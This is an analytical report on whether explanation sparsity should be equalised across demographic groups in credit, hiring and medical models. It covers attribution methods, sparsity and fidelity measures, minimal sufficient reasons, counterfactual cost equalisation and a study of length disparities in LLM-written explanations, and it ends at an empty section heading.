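# Should explanation sparsity be equal across groups?

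## How explanation length is measured and compared across groups

Lenders, employers and hospitals use predictive models to help decide whom to lend to, promote or treat. Many of these are black-box models, whose workings users cannot read directly, so software often supplies a local explanation, which describes why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. An explanation is sparse when it uses few features. If a bank refuses two loan applicants, for example, the explanation of the first refusal might list two features, the length of the loan and the balance of the applicant's current account. The explanation of the second might list five, adding savings, time in the present job and number of earlier loans, which makes it less sparse than the first.

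One such pair proves little. The difference becomes a question of fairness when it follows group lines, for example if refusals of women list five features on average and refusals of men list two. This difference in averages is the sparsity gap. The bank could leave it alone, adjust the explanations until it disappears, or change the model. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) raised the question of which to do in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, and held that a sparsity gap is not inherently a problem, since it may reflect how the model works. Any answer depends on what is counted, and researchers count different things.

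### From a prediction to a list of features

Most such lists begin as a feature attribution, which scores every input feature by its importance to the output. The score is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Features with scores near zero drop off the list, so its length depends on the method used to compute the scores.

LIME, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original input. The linear model is a surrogate for the model being explained, and its coefficients are the scores. Before the fitting starts, the user sets a maximum number of features, K, which limits the length of the explanation.

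SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output, reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and note how far the expected output moves at each step. Averaging over every possible order of revealing gives feature *i* the score

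$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The scores add up to the distance between this applicant's output and the average output. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to $\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the applicant's distance from the average. So two applicants can face identical weights and still receive explanations of different length, because the one who is close to average on most features collects scores close to zero. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe SHAP as the dominant method today.

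A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes slightly. The plain-gradient method takes that rate at the applicant's own values and uses it as the score. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed for neural networks, instead picks a neutral baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line from there to the real input $x$, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

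$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These scores add up to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. Their paper includes a small example of what the plain gradient misses. A model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its single feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the plain gradient is zero, although the feature accounts for the whole rise from the baseline. The model relied on the feature if reliance means contribution (the feature moved the output away from the baseline), but not if it means sensitivity (a small change in the feature would change the output).

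The choice of attribution method can by itself double the length of an explanation, so any sparsity gap between groups depends on the method used to measure it. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley calculation gives half to each, and they concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

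### Measures of length

Suppose the bank's model has five features and predicts a default risk of 0.30 on average. SHAP scores for the two refused applicants might be

- first applicant: (0.70, −0.29, 0.006, 0.003, 0.001), for a predicted risk of 0.72;
- second applicant: (0.50, −0.30, 0.12, 0.06, 0.02), for a predicted risk of 0.70.

The simplest measure is a count. Dai and colleagues count the features whose score $w_i$ exceeds a threshold *t*, which they set at 0.01:

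$$C(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}[w_i > t]$$

The condition as printed excludes any feature with a negative score, however large. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) take absolute values in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, which fixes this. The two applicants then have counts of two and five, but raising the threshold to 0.1 changes the counts to two and three. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in their signal-processing study *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, regard this dependence on the threshold as a defect of the measure.

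A second weakness of a fixed threshold, which matters more for comparing groups, is that the count depends on the overall size of the scores. Halving all of the second applicant's scores reduces the count at 0.1 from three to two, although the features' relative importance stays the same. Since SHAP scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average output, a group whose predictions are further from that average can have longer lists just because its scores are bigger.

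The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth, avoids both troubles. Sort the absolute scores from smallest to largest, write $w_{(k)}$ for the *k*-th of them, and compute

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{w_{(k)}}{\sum_j |w_j|}\left(\frac{d - k + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}\right)$$

The Gini index is 0 when all features matter equally and highest when one feature has all the importance. That maximum is 0.8 with five features and approaches 1 as the number of features grows. Hurley and Rickard checked fifteen measures of sparsity against six properties that such a measure should have, including scale invariance, and only the Gini index had all six.

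Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use entropy. They turn the scores into shares, $p_i = |w_i| / \sum_j |w_j|$, and compute $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is 0 when one feature has all the credit and $\ln d$ when all $d$ features share it equally. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cautions that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. The same is true of the Gini index, because an applicant reads a list and neither index measures how many lines it has.

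| Measure | First applicant | Second applicant | Sparser when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.01 in size | 2 | 5 | lower |
| Scores above 0.1 in size | 2 | 3 | lower |
| Gini index | 0.67 | 0.48 | higher |
| Entropy | 0.66 | 1.21 | lower |

Both Dai and colleagues and Dhaini and colleagues use "sparsity" to mean the count, or the count as a share of all features, even though a higher count means a less sparse explanation. In their results, the group with the higher "sparsity" therefore has the longer explanations. From here on, this report uses "sparse" only to mean short.

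### Fidelity

Deleting lines shortens any explanation, so length means little without a check on fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Researchers commonly measure fidelity in one of two ways.

Where the explanation is a surrogate, they compare its outputs with the model's. Ribeiro and colleagues take altered copies *z* of the input and add up the squared disagreements between the model *f* and the surrogate *g*, weighting each copy by its closeness $\pi_x(z)$ to the original:

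$$L = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

A small total means the surrogate is faithful. LIME looks for a surrogate that keeps this total low using at most K features, so the trade-off between length and fidelity is part of its design.

The other measure, the prediction gap, needs no surrogate. Dai and colleagues hold an applicant's *k* highest-scoring features fixed, add random noise to all the others, and measure how much the predicted probability changes, averaged over 1,000 draws. If the features left out of the explanation are unimportant, the probability should barely change, so a large prediction gap means low fidelity.

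Two details of this test limit what it can show about length. First, *k* is five for everyone, so the test evaluates a five-feature explanation for each person even when the count for that person is two or ten. Second, the noise is small, so the test detects how sensitive the output is to a feature but can miss how much the feature contributed to it. A feature on the flat part of a curve looks unimportant even if it did a lot to bring the output to that level. The fidelity gap, which is the difference between groups in average fidelity, has the same limits as the fidelity measure used to compute it.

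### Comparing two groups

To find a sparsity gap, researchers split the test data by a protected attribute such as sex or race, measure the length of every explanation, and subtract one group's average from the other's:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{x \in \text{group }1} C(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{x \in \text{group }0} C(x)$$

Some gap between groups will nearly always appear by chance, which is why a significance test is used. The usual choice is the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one group's values tend to be higher. Dai and colleagues randomly split each dataset into training and test portions five times and ran the test on the resulting five averages per group. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is then 2/252, or about 0.008, which occurs when every average in one group exceeds every average in the other. Such a result means that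 the gap kept the same direction across the random splits. It is weaker evidence about new applicants, because the five runs draw on the same people. Dai and colleagues also made 36 such comparisons for sparsity alone, so about two false positives would be expected at the usual 5% level.

Dhaini and colleagues applied the test to the individual explanations within each run. This uses far more data, and brings the opposite danger, that a trivial gap becomes significant. They therefore added an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap by the typical spread within the groups:

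$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_M - \bar{x}_F}{\sqrt{(\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_F^2)/2}}$$

They treated a *d* of at least 0.2, in either direction, as considerable. If explanation lengths have a standard deviation of two features, a gap of one feature gives *d* = 0.5. No reader would notice a gap of a tenth of a feature (*d* = 0.05), but with 10,000 people in each group it would very probably pass the significance test. Across all their measures of explanation quality, 72.4% of comparisons were significant, but only 54.8% were also considerable.

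### What "equalising" can mean

People who propose to equalise explanation length may mean quite different things. The simplest is a feature cap, which sets the same maximum number of features for everybody. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant cap, K, in their experiments, but noted that it could vary with what the user can handle or from one case to the next. A cap does not necessarily close the gap between groups. If three men have explanations of two, two and five features and three women have five, five and two, the averages are three for men and four for women. A cap of three lowers them to 2.33 and 2.67. Only a fixed length, such as exactly three features for everyone, is guaranteed to remove the gap, and it does so partly by giving some applicants a third feature that hardly affected their result.

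Equal group averages are a different target. A bank could reach it by lengthening the men's explanations or by shortening the women's. Two groups with the same average can also differ in what their members receive. A group in which half the members get one feature and half get seven has the same average as a group in which everyone gets four.

The remaining option is to add a penalty such as $\lambda\,|\text{gap}|$ to whatever the system already minimises, where $\lambda$ sets how much fidelity or accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. A penalty inside the explanation method alters the explanations but not the decisions, while one in the model's training can alter the decisions too. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) takes the second approach. It presents a training objective for medical image classifiers that penalises group differences in how much each feature contributes,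 because positive and negative differences can cancel and leave the outputs looking equal. The objective targets contributions rather than the number of features, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other, since two groups can have equally long lists of different features. A penalty on the count itself is also hard to optimise because, as Hurley and Rickard point out, counts change in jumps and give an optimiser no slope to follow, which is a reason to penalise a smoother measure instead.

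### The people described and the people who read

The groups in a sparsity gap are the people the explanations describe, but often someone else reads the explanations. In Dai and colleagues' main example, a doctor reads explanations of predictions about male and female patients. A loan officer is in much the same position. If women's explanations are longer, the same officer has more to read in women's files, and the women bear the consequences of any hurried or confused reading. If applicants read their own explanations, the women do the extra reading themselves, though they may also learn more about why the bank refused them.

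Readers also differ in what they can use. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that a difference in complexity might not trouble developers but could matter a lot to laypeople. In some places, applicants now have a legal right to an explanation. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken".

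Applicants may receive a prose explanation instead of a list of scores. Van den Bulck and colleagues doubt that a layperson can interpret a SHAP value of +0.135, and study explanations that a large language model writes in prose from the three highest-scoring features. One refused applicant would read that a requested term of 48 months was far above the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The prompt supplied three top features for everyone, but the texts could still differ in how many features they mentioned, because the prompt also included the rest of the applicant's profile and the language models sometimes brought in further features from it. In a German credit dataset, one of the models, gpt-4o-mini, mentioned 3.1% of the remaining features for older applicants and 1.0% for younger ones, even when the prompt withheld their ages.

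## The case for leaving differences in place

A sparsity gap, meaning a difference in the length of explanations between groups, can arise without any fault in the explanation method. Dai and colleagues hold that gaps in fidelity and consistency, by contrast, always mean that the method is creating or amplifying a problem. They illustrate the harm of a fidelity gap with a diagnostic model that wrongly relies on the hospital's name and the patient's zip code. The explanations for male patients show this, so doctors distrust the model and use their own judgment. The explanations for female patients wrongly list fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women. A gap in consistency, meaning how well repeated explanations of the same prediction agree, can also do harm, because doctors who test an explanation by requesting it several times would end up using explanations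 more often for one group than for the other.

Those who favor leaving differences in place argue that if a bank's model has a more complex decision boundary for women than for men, or relies on more features for women, then faithful explanations of decisions about women may well be longer. If this causes the gap, the longer explanations describe the model correctly, and forcing all explanations to the same length may make them much less faithful.

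Each of these conditions can fail. A complex boundary does not always take more features to describe. A rule that approves incomes between 20,000 and 30,000 or above 50,000 switches between approval and rejection three times but uses one feature, while a weighted sum of ten features has a flat boundary. The gap may also have another source. More than half of the significant sparsity gaps that Dai and colleagues found were in logistic regressions, which apply one set of weights to everyone, so a more complex boundary for one group cannot explain them. Finally, equalising reduces fidelity only when it removes something that matters. A bank that lengthened the men's lists instead would lose no fidelity.

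### A worked example

Suppose a bank scores applicants on five features that are independent of one another and each have a variance of 1. The model's score is $3x_1 + 2x_2$ for group A and $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ for group B. The variance of such a score is the sum of its squared weights, which makes 13 for group A and 5 for group B. An explanation that lists the *k* most heavily weighted features therefore reproduces this share of the variance:

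$$\text{share}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \beta_i^2}{\sum_{i} \beta_i^2}$$

| Features listed | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 20% |
| 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Complete explanations list two features in group A and five in group B, a sparsity gap of three. Capping explanations at two features closes that gap but creates a fidelity gap of 60 percentage points, because group A's explanations stay complete while group B's lose three features. Suppose the features follow a normal distribution and the bank approves every score above zero. Someone who knew only the two listed features could then predict every decision in group A but only 72% of those in group B, where guessing would get 50%. With a cap of three, the figure for group B rises to 78%.

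However, the size of the loss depends on the weights. If group B's score were $3x_1 + 3x_2 + 0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 0.5x_5$, the complete explanation would still have five features and the sparsity gap would still be three, but the top two features would reproduce 96% of the variance. Group B would then lose very little under a cap of two. So the sparsity gap alone does not show how much would be lost by closing it, and Dai and colleagues' warning applies fully only where many features carry similar weight.

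### The shortest explanation that settles a decision

Shares of variance suit a score, but many applicants receive only a yes or a no. A faithful explanation of such a decision has a definite minimum length. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a journal that screens papers automatically and tells an author that a paper was rejected for having more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason because, while they hold, no change in the paper's other features can alter the decision.

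Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, call such a set of features a certificate. The size of the smallest one, for a model *f* and an input *x*, is

$$C(f, x) = \min_{S} \{\, |S| : f(y) = f(x) \text{ for every } y \text{ with } y_S = x_S \,\}$$

where *S* is a set of features and *y* is any input that has the same values as *x* on those features. Other researchers use other names for much the same idea. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) has "PI-explanations", and the term in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) is "abduction-based".

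Now suppose the bank approves applicants in group A if they pass a single test, such as having enough savings, and applicants in group B if they pass at least three of five tests. One test result settles any decision in group A, but it takes three to settle one in group B. If an explanation for an approval in group B lists only two passes, the applicant could have failed the other three tests and been refused. Explaining a refusal likewise takes three fails. A cap of two features would therefore leave everyone in group B without an explanation that settles the decision, while everyone in group A would still get one.

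This limit is strict only if the explanation must hold without exception. Blanc and colleagues also describe approximate certificates, which need to fix the decision only with high probability. LIME's developers had proposed these in later work. If applicants pass each unlisted test half the time, independently of the others, then applicants with two listed passes are approved in 87.5% of cases, and those with one listed pass in 69%. A two-feature explanation would therefore be a fairly good guide to decisions in group B, though it could not guarantee them.

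It is also hard to tell whether a given list is as short as it could be. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone else who passes nine other tests. For an applicant who qualifies both ways, the guarantor alone is a sufficient reason. The nine tests together are also sufficient, but dropping any one of them from that list would leave the decision open. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) notes that lists of such different lengths can exist for one classifier. A common procedure starts with all the features and removes each one in turn if the remaining features still fix the decision. As *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) points out, the result depends on the order. If the procedure removes the guarantor first, the applicant gets nine items instead of one.

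Finding the shortest list is practical only for some models. Barceló and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time for linear models, but is NP-complete (no known fast method always works) for a generalised form of decision tree and harder still for neural networks. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) shows that the problem is also hard for ordinary decision trees. A bank that defends longer lists for women as the shortest faithful ones will therefore often be unable to prove it, and part of the gap may exist because the search missed shorter lists.

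Even the exact minimum number of features needed to explain a decision can differ between groups that face the same rule. Suppose the bank approves everyone who passes at least two of five tests. The shortest explanation of an approval lists two passed tests, while the shortest explanation of a refusal lists four failed ones. If the bank approves 80% of men and 40% of women, the shortest explanations average 2.4 features for men and 3.2 for women. The gap is real and the explanations are faithful, but it comes from women's lower approval rate, since the model treats all five features alike for everyone.

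Weighted scores behave similarly. The method in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) starts from the slack, the distance between an applicant's score and the threshold. The more slack, the more features can change without reversing the decision, and the shorter the explanation can be. A group whose members tend to score close to the threshold can have longer explanations for that reason alone.

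### What an auditor can learn from the gap

Dai and colleagues add that checking for a sparsity gap can reveal something about the model. If so, a bank that equalises its explanations before anyone examines them destroys that evidence.

An admissions rule in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) shows how this could happen. A college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features, which the college should not use. Men with good grades always get in, so the explanation of a man's refusal needs only one item, his poor grades. Nancy has good grades but is refused, and her explanation needs three items: she failed the exam, she is not male, and she does not come from a rich hometown. As long as the college refuses some women like Nancy, women's refusals have longer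 explanations on average than men's, and the extra length comes from the discrimination.

Suppose the college now caps explanations at two items and tells Nancy only about the exam and her hometown. Those two items are not a sufficient reason for her rejection, because Scott, who matches her on everything except sex, gets in. The cap has removed the one item that would have shown Nancy that her sex counted against her.

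Still, a difference in length is only a reason to look further. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature, so the test depends on which features appear, not how many. In the college example, good grades and a passed exam make a two-item reason for admission, and so do good grades and being male, but only the second includes a protected feature. The two-out-of-five rule above produced a gap in length without using sex at all.

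A bank could keep complete explanations on file for auditors and send applicants shorter ones. The diagnostic argument is therefore a strong reason to measure the gap before changing anything and to keep the complete explanations, but a weaker reason to send them to every applicant.

### Explanations as useful simplifications

The case for leaving the gap in place also assumes that fidelity should take priority whenever it conflicts with ease of reading. Dai and colleagues themselves mention that longer explanations may increase cognitive load for one group. Another objection is that, according to many philosophers of science, a good explanation can be partly false.

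The stock example of what philosophers call an idealisation, a deliberate distortion, is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Sullivan (2024) recounts in *SIDEs* that the law assumes gas particles do not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result, and leaving them out makes this clear. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) compares simplified models of black-box systems to scientific models and regards them as an indirect path to understanding. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that people can understand a subject to some degree without an actual explanation of it. If these writers are right, a shortened list is not defective just because it is incomplete.

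Sullivan does not accept every simplification, though. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The modellers had to drop this shortcut because it shifted too much of the blame from highways to farms. Sullivan applies a theory of idealisation on which a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the result. One way to test an explanation against this standard is to remove any of the features it treats as irrelevant and see whether the model still gives the same decision. This test is very close to asking whether the listed features are a sufficient reason for the decision.

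By this test, a cap of two features is harmless in group A but fails in group B, where the unlisted features can overturn the decision. The idealisation argument therefore gives little support to equal lengths. It supports limiting each explanation to the features that made a difference, and the number of such features can vary between groups. It does favour a cap in the variant where two features accounted for 96% of group B's score, since the other three rarely matter there.

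The argument is stronger when it takes the explanation's purpose into account, because the right length depends partly on what the reader is trying to do. Sullivan separates explanations that help people understand a decision from those that offer recourse, meaning steps a person could take to get a different result. Fidelity does not always come first, since a recourse explanation may leave out even the main reasons for a decision, as long as the reader knows that it is advice and not an account of how the model works. A refused applicant in group B who wants to know what to do next may be better off with two things she can change than with all five features. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs the features that produced it.

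It is doubtful that capped lists from today's methods count as good idealisations. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP probably distort more than the irrelevant features, and knows of no experiment that applies the removal test to them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that approximations are useful to experts who know where they break down, but can mislead a layperson who takes them as a description of how the model functions. A physicist knows that the gas law fails at high pressure, but an applicant in group B who receives two features cannot tell that the bank left out three others of equal weight. The bank could tell her so, for instance by stating that the two features account for 40% of the variation in scores. She would then know that the explanation was incomplete, but would still learn less about her refusal than an applicant in group A.

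## The case for equalising explanation length

The main argument for equalising explanation length is that longer explanations may be harder to use. If so, mistakes about the group that receives them are more likely to go unnoticed and uncontested, and its members will find it harder to work out what to do next. This argument applies even if the model is equally accurate for both groups and every explanation is complete and faithful.

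Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 50 refusals in each group are due to a wrong entry for one of the features in the explanation. A loan officer has time to check three features per applicant against the original documents. Men's explanations list two features, so the officer finds all 50 errors. Women's explanations list five, so the officer finds about 30, and about 20 women stay refused because of errors the officer would have caught in a man's file.

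Shortening the women's lists would not necessarily help the women, though. If the bank cut the lists to two features, the officer would check both but find only about 20 of the 50 errors, because the other 30 would concern features no longer shown. The argument therefore depends on how much less carefully officers read longer lists. If they notice only one error in five on a five-line list, for example, they find 10, and the two-line list is better.

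### Complexity gaps as bias

Dhaini and colleagues treat gaps in complexity between groups as a form of bias. They define complexity by how easily users can understand an explanation, so they prefer sparse explanations and infer that a significant gap makes explanations harder for one group to understand. They think a fidelity gap concerns everyone who uses explanations, but a complexity gap matters less for developers than for laypeople. Equal length would therefore be more important in a refusal letter than in a tool that engineers use for debugging.

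They urge practitioners to audit explanations separately for each subgroup, and want regulators to require fair explanations alongside fair models and fair data. If explanation quality varies by gender in a task where gender should be irrelevant, they see "a potential red flag". Their experiments compared explanations of model outputs for male and female inputs, measuring how many words received high scores and how unevenly the scores were spread. The experiments involved no human readers, so it is an assumption that such differences make one group's explanations harder to understand, although a plausible one for large differences.

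### Equal costs for counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change in the input for the decision to be different. A refused applicant might learn that she would have got the loan with $500 more income a month and no second credit card. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Explain it in the Same Way!*, developed a method for making such explanations equally demanding for two groups. They start from the closest counterfactual, the smallest change that works:

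$$x_{\text{cf}} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \ell\big(f(x'), y'\big) + \lambda\,\theta(x', x)$$

Here *x* is the applicant's actual data, *y′* is the decision she wants, and $\ell$ is a penalty if the model *f* does not give that decision for the changed data *x′*. The distance $\theta$ between the two sets of data is the cost of the counterfactual, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Artelt and Hammer call counterfactual explanations group-fair if their costs have about the same distribution in both groups. For practical use they relax this to about the same average:

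$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{group }1}\big[\theta(x_{\text{cf}}, x)\big] \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{group }0}\big[\theta(x_{\text{cf}}, x)\big]$$

As an example of unfairness, they describe a bank that, in its explanations, asks men on average for a small increase in monthly income and women for a large one.

Both of those explanations list a single feature, so there can be a gap in cost without a gap in length. In their experiments, cost is the sum of the absolute changes across all features, so changing one feature by three units has the same cost as changing three features by one unit each. Their results therefore concern how much people's features have to change, and apply to the number of features only by analogy.

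The method leaves the model as it is, unlike earlier work that retrained the model to equalise these costs. It has three steps.

1. Compute the cost of the closest counterfactual for a sample of people from each group, and find the group with the higher average. This is the worse-off group.
2. For each new applicant, from either group, draw a target cost *z* at random from the worse-off group's costs.
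3. Search for the counterfactual that minimises $\theta + a\,\ell + b\,\max(0,\, z - \theta)$, where *a* and *b* are weights.

The last term penalises a counterfactual for costing less than the target. (Artelt and Hammer describe a penalty for costing more, but in their formula the penalty grows as the cost falls below the target, and their results fit the formula.) When *b* is greater than 1, the penalty outweighs the usual preference for small changes. An applicant whose lowest-cost counterfactual costs less than *z* then gets one that costs about *z*, while an applicant whose lowest-cost counterfactual costs more than *z* still gets that one.

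The procedure therefore raises costs in both groups. Suppose everyone in group A could win approval at a cost of 1, while half of group B could do so at 1 and the other half at 3. The averages are 1 and 2, and the target is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Group A's average rises to 2. Group B's rises to 2.5, because its members with a cost of 1 sometimes draw a target of 3, while those with a cost of 3 stay at 3 whichever target they draw. The gap between the averages falls from 1 to 0.5.

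Artelt and Hammer tested the method on three datasets: 30,000 credit card customers, 20,798 law school applicants, and 1,994 records of US communities with high or low crime rates. They compared groups by sex in the first two and by race in the third. They used three kinds of model on each dataset, for nine combinations in total. The table shows median costs for four of them, before and after equalising.

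| Data and model | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, logistic regression | 1.75 → 2.06 | 1.20 → 1.91 | 0.55 → 0.15 |
| Crime, naive Bayes | 7.06 → 7.21 | 5.47 → 8.16 | 1.59 → 0.95 |
| Credit, logistic regression | 0.96 → 1.62 | 0.97 → 1.65 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
| Law, logistic regression | 1.80 → 2.60 | 1.81 → 2.63 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Only the crime data had large initial gaps between groups, and the method reduced them for every model. With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, it overcorrected, so the group that started with the lower cost ended with the higher one. Median cost rose for both groups in all nine combinations of dataset and model. On the credit data with logistic regression, both groups' costs rose by about 70%, although there was almost no gap to close.

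Artelt and Hammer also tried "plausible" counterfactuals, which have to match a real record in the training data. Five of the 18 medians fell, including one on the crime data, from 74.42 to 58.88. A penalty for falling short of a target cannot by itself lower a median, so these falls probably come from other differences between the two searches, such as the weights they used. The other 13 medians rose, some of them steeply. On the credit data with logistic regression, medians of 3.81 and 3.65 rose to 10.33 and 10.41, and the gap between them narrowed by less than 0.1.

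### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers call it levelling down when someone achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without improving anyone else's position. The objection is that this benefits nobody. Artelt and Hammer do not discuss the objection, and they regard unfairness in these explanations as a harm to eliminate as far as possible. Yet on the crime data with logistic regression, the median cost rose from 1.75 to 2.06 even for the group that equalising was supposed to help.

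Applicants who face these higher costs also get worse information. An applicant who needs $200 more a month for approval may be told that $400 more would be enough. This is true, but it leaves out the easier route, so she may wait another year before reapplying, or give up. Because the target is random, two applicants with identical files can also receive different advice, which is itself a kind of unfairness.

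One reply is that the effort someone needs to qualify can matter relative to the effort others need. If a law school has a fixed number of places, an easier route for men means that more men reach the standard first and fewer places remain for women. A smaller gap could then help women even if their own route became somewhat longer. The reply is much weaker for a bank that lends to everyone who meets its criteria, since one applicant's success doesn't reduce another's chance of a loan.

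Another possible defence of a more demanding recommendation is that it leaves a safety margin in case the bank updates its model before the applicant reapplies, but the penalty term does not guarantee such a margin. It rewards only distance, so the search can add distance by changing features that barely affect the decision. A bank that wanted a margin would do better to require a higher predicted chance of approval and tell the applicant that it had done so.

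People who think equality is good in itself can accept that levelling down makes things worse overall, as long as they hold that it makes things better in one respect. This position is consistent, but it does little to justify the outcome on the credit data, where large losses produced almost no gain in equality. It better supports a gentler version of the method that sets targets only for the better-off group. In the example with groups A and B, this would raise A's average to 2 and leave B's at 2, closing the gap without making B worse off. B would still gain nothing, except where the groups compete.

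For lists of features, the best reply is that equality does not require levelling down, which would mean making some people's explanations worse to match others'. A list of five features can be cut to three. If the two omitted features hardly affected the decision, the reader has less work and loses little, and nobody else's explanation gets worse. Women's longer lists can therefore be shortened to match men's, instead of men's being padded, provided that the loss of fidelity is small enough. Counterfactual explanations are different because the closest counterfactual is already the easiest route to approval. An explanation method that keeps the model fixed can equalise the difficulty of these routes only by giving some people a harder one.

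### Length that tracks nothing in the decision

Equalising explanation length is easiest to defend when the extra length reflects no difference in the decision. Veldanda (2026) studied such a case in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, defining verbosity disparity as systematic differences between demographic groups in the length and elaborateness of explanations for identical decisions. The study measured the number of words and the number of distinct reasons, which a program estimated by grouping sentences with similar meanings. Neither measure counts input features, though the number of reasons comes closer.

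Veldanda wrote 80 prompt templates, 20 each for hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgment. Each template described a person and a final decision, such as a rejected loan application, and asked a language model to explain the decision. Veldanda made two prompts from each template that differed only in the person's demographic group, usually signalled by the name. Running the prompts on five models produced 400 pairs of explanations. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B.

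The two explanations in a pair differed on average by 29.9 words (median 13.5) and 3.7 distinct reasons (median 2). The facts and the decision were the same within each pair, so neither can explain the differences in length. The language model was justifying a decision it had not made, so Dai and colleagues' defence of a sparsity gap, that it may describe how the model works, does not apply.

It is less clear whether these differences amount to unequal treatment of groups. The averages use absolute differences, which are never negative and don't show which of the two texts is longer. Veldanda tests whether the typical difference is significantly above zero, and almost any change in wording passes that test. The study describes no control in which both names come from the same group, and replacing one man's name with another's might also change the length by a dozen words.

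Signed differences, which show the direction of the gap, are better evidence. Explanations for women were 17.3 words longer on average than those for men, and longer in 60% of 105 pairs. Explanations for Muslims had 1.55 fewer reasons on average than those for Christians and were 14.2 words shorter, but these averages come from only eight templates, and the difference in words was not significant. For race and age, the average differences were under three words. Of 25 signed comparisons of length and other qualities, Veldanda marks four as significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one.

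Much of the overall disparity came from Qwen3, whose explanations differed by 74.0 words on average, against 12.6 for LLaMA. Veldanda found that Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Two possible causes are bias and the limit of 512 tokens (units of text, often shorter than a word) on each response. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Veldanda removed this reasoning before counting words. If the reasoning used up most of the limit, little room remained for the explanation.

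Veldanda told the two models with the largest disparities either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the difference in word count for either model, though for GPT-OSS the difference in the number of reasons fell modestly, from 4.2 to about 3.2. A bank that wanted equal length would have to enforce it another way, such as with a fixed template, or choose a model whose explanations vary less, which Veldanda considers the most effective step available.

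Veldanda counts a shorter explanation as a disadvantage because it may give less thorough reasons, while Dhaini and colleagues count a longer one as a disadvantage because it may be harder to understand. The women in these prompts did better than the men by Veldanda's standard and worse by Dhaini's. This disagreement strengthens the case for equal length when the facts are the same, because whichever length is better, a person's name is no reason to give it to one applicant and not another.

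### Legal rules that favour short explanations

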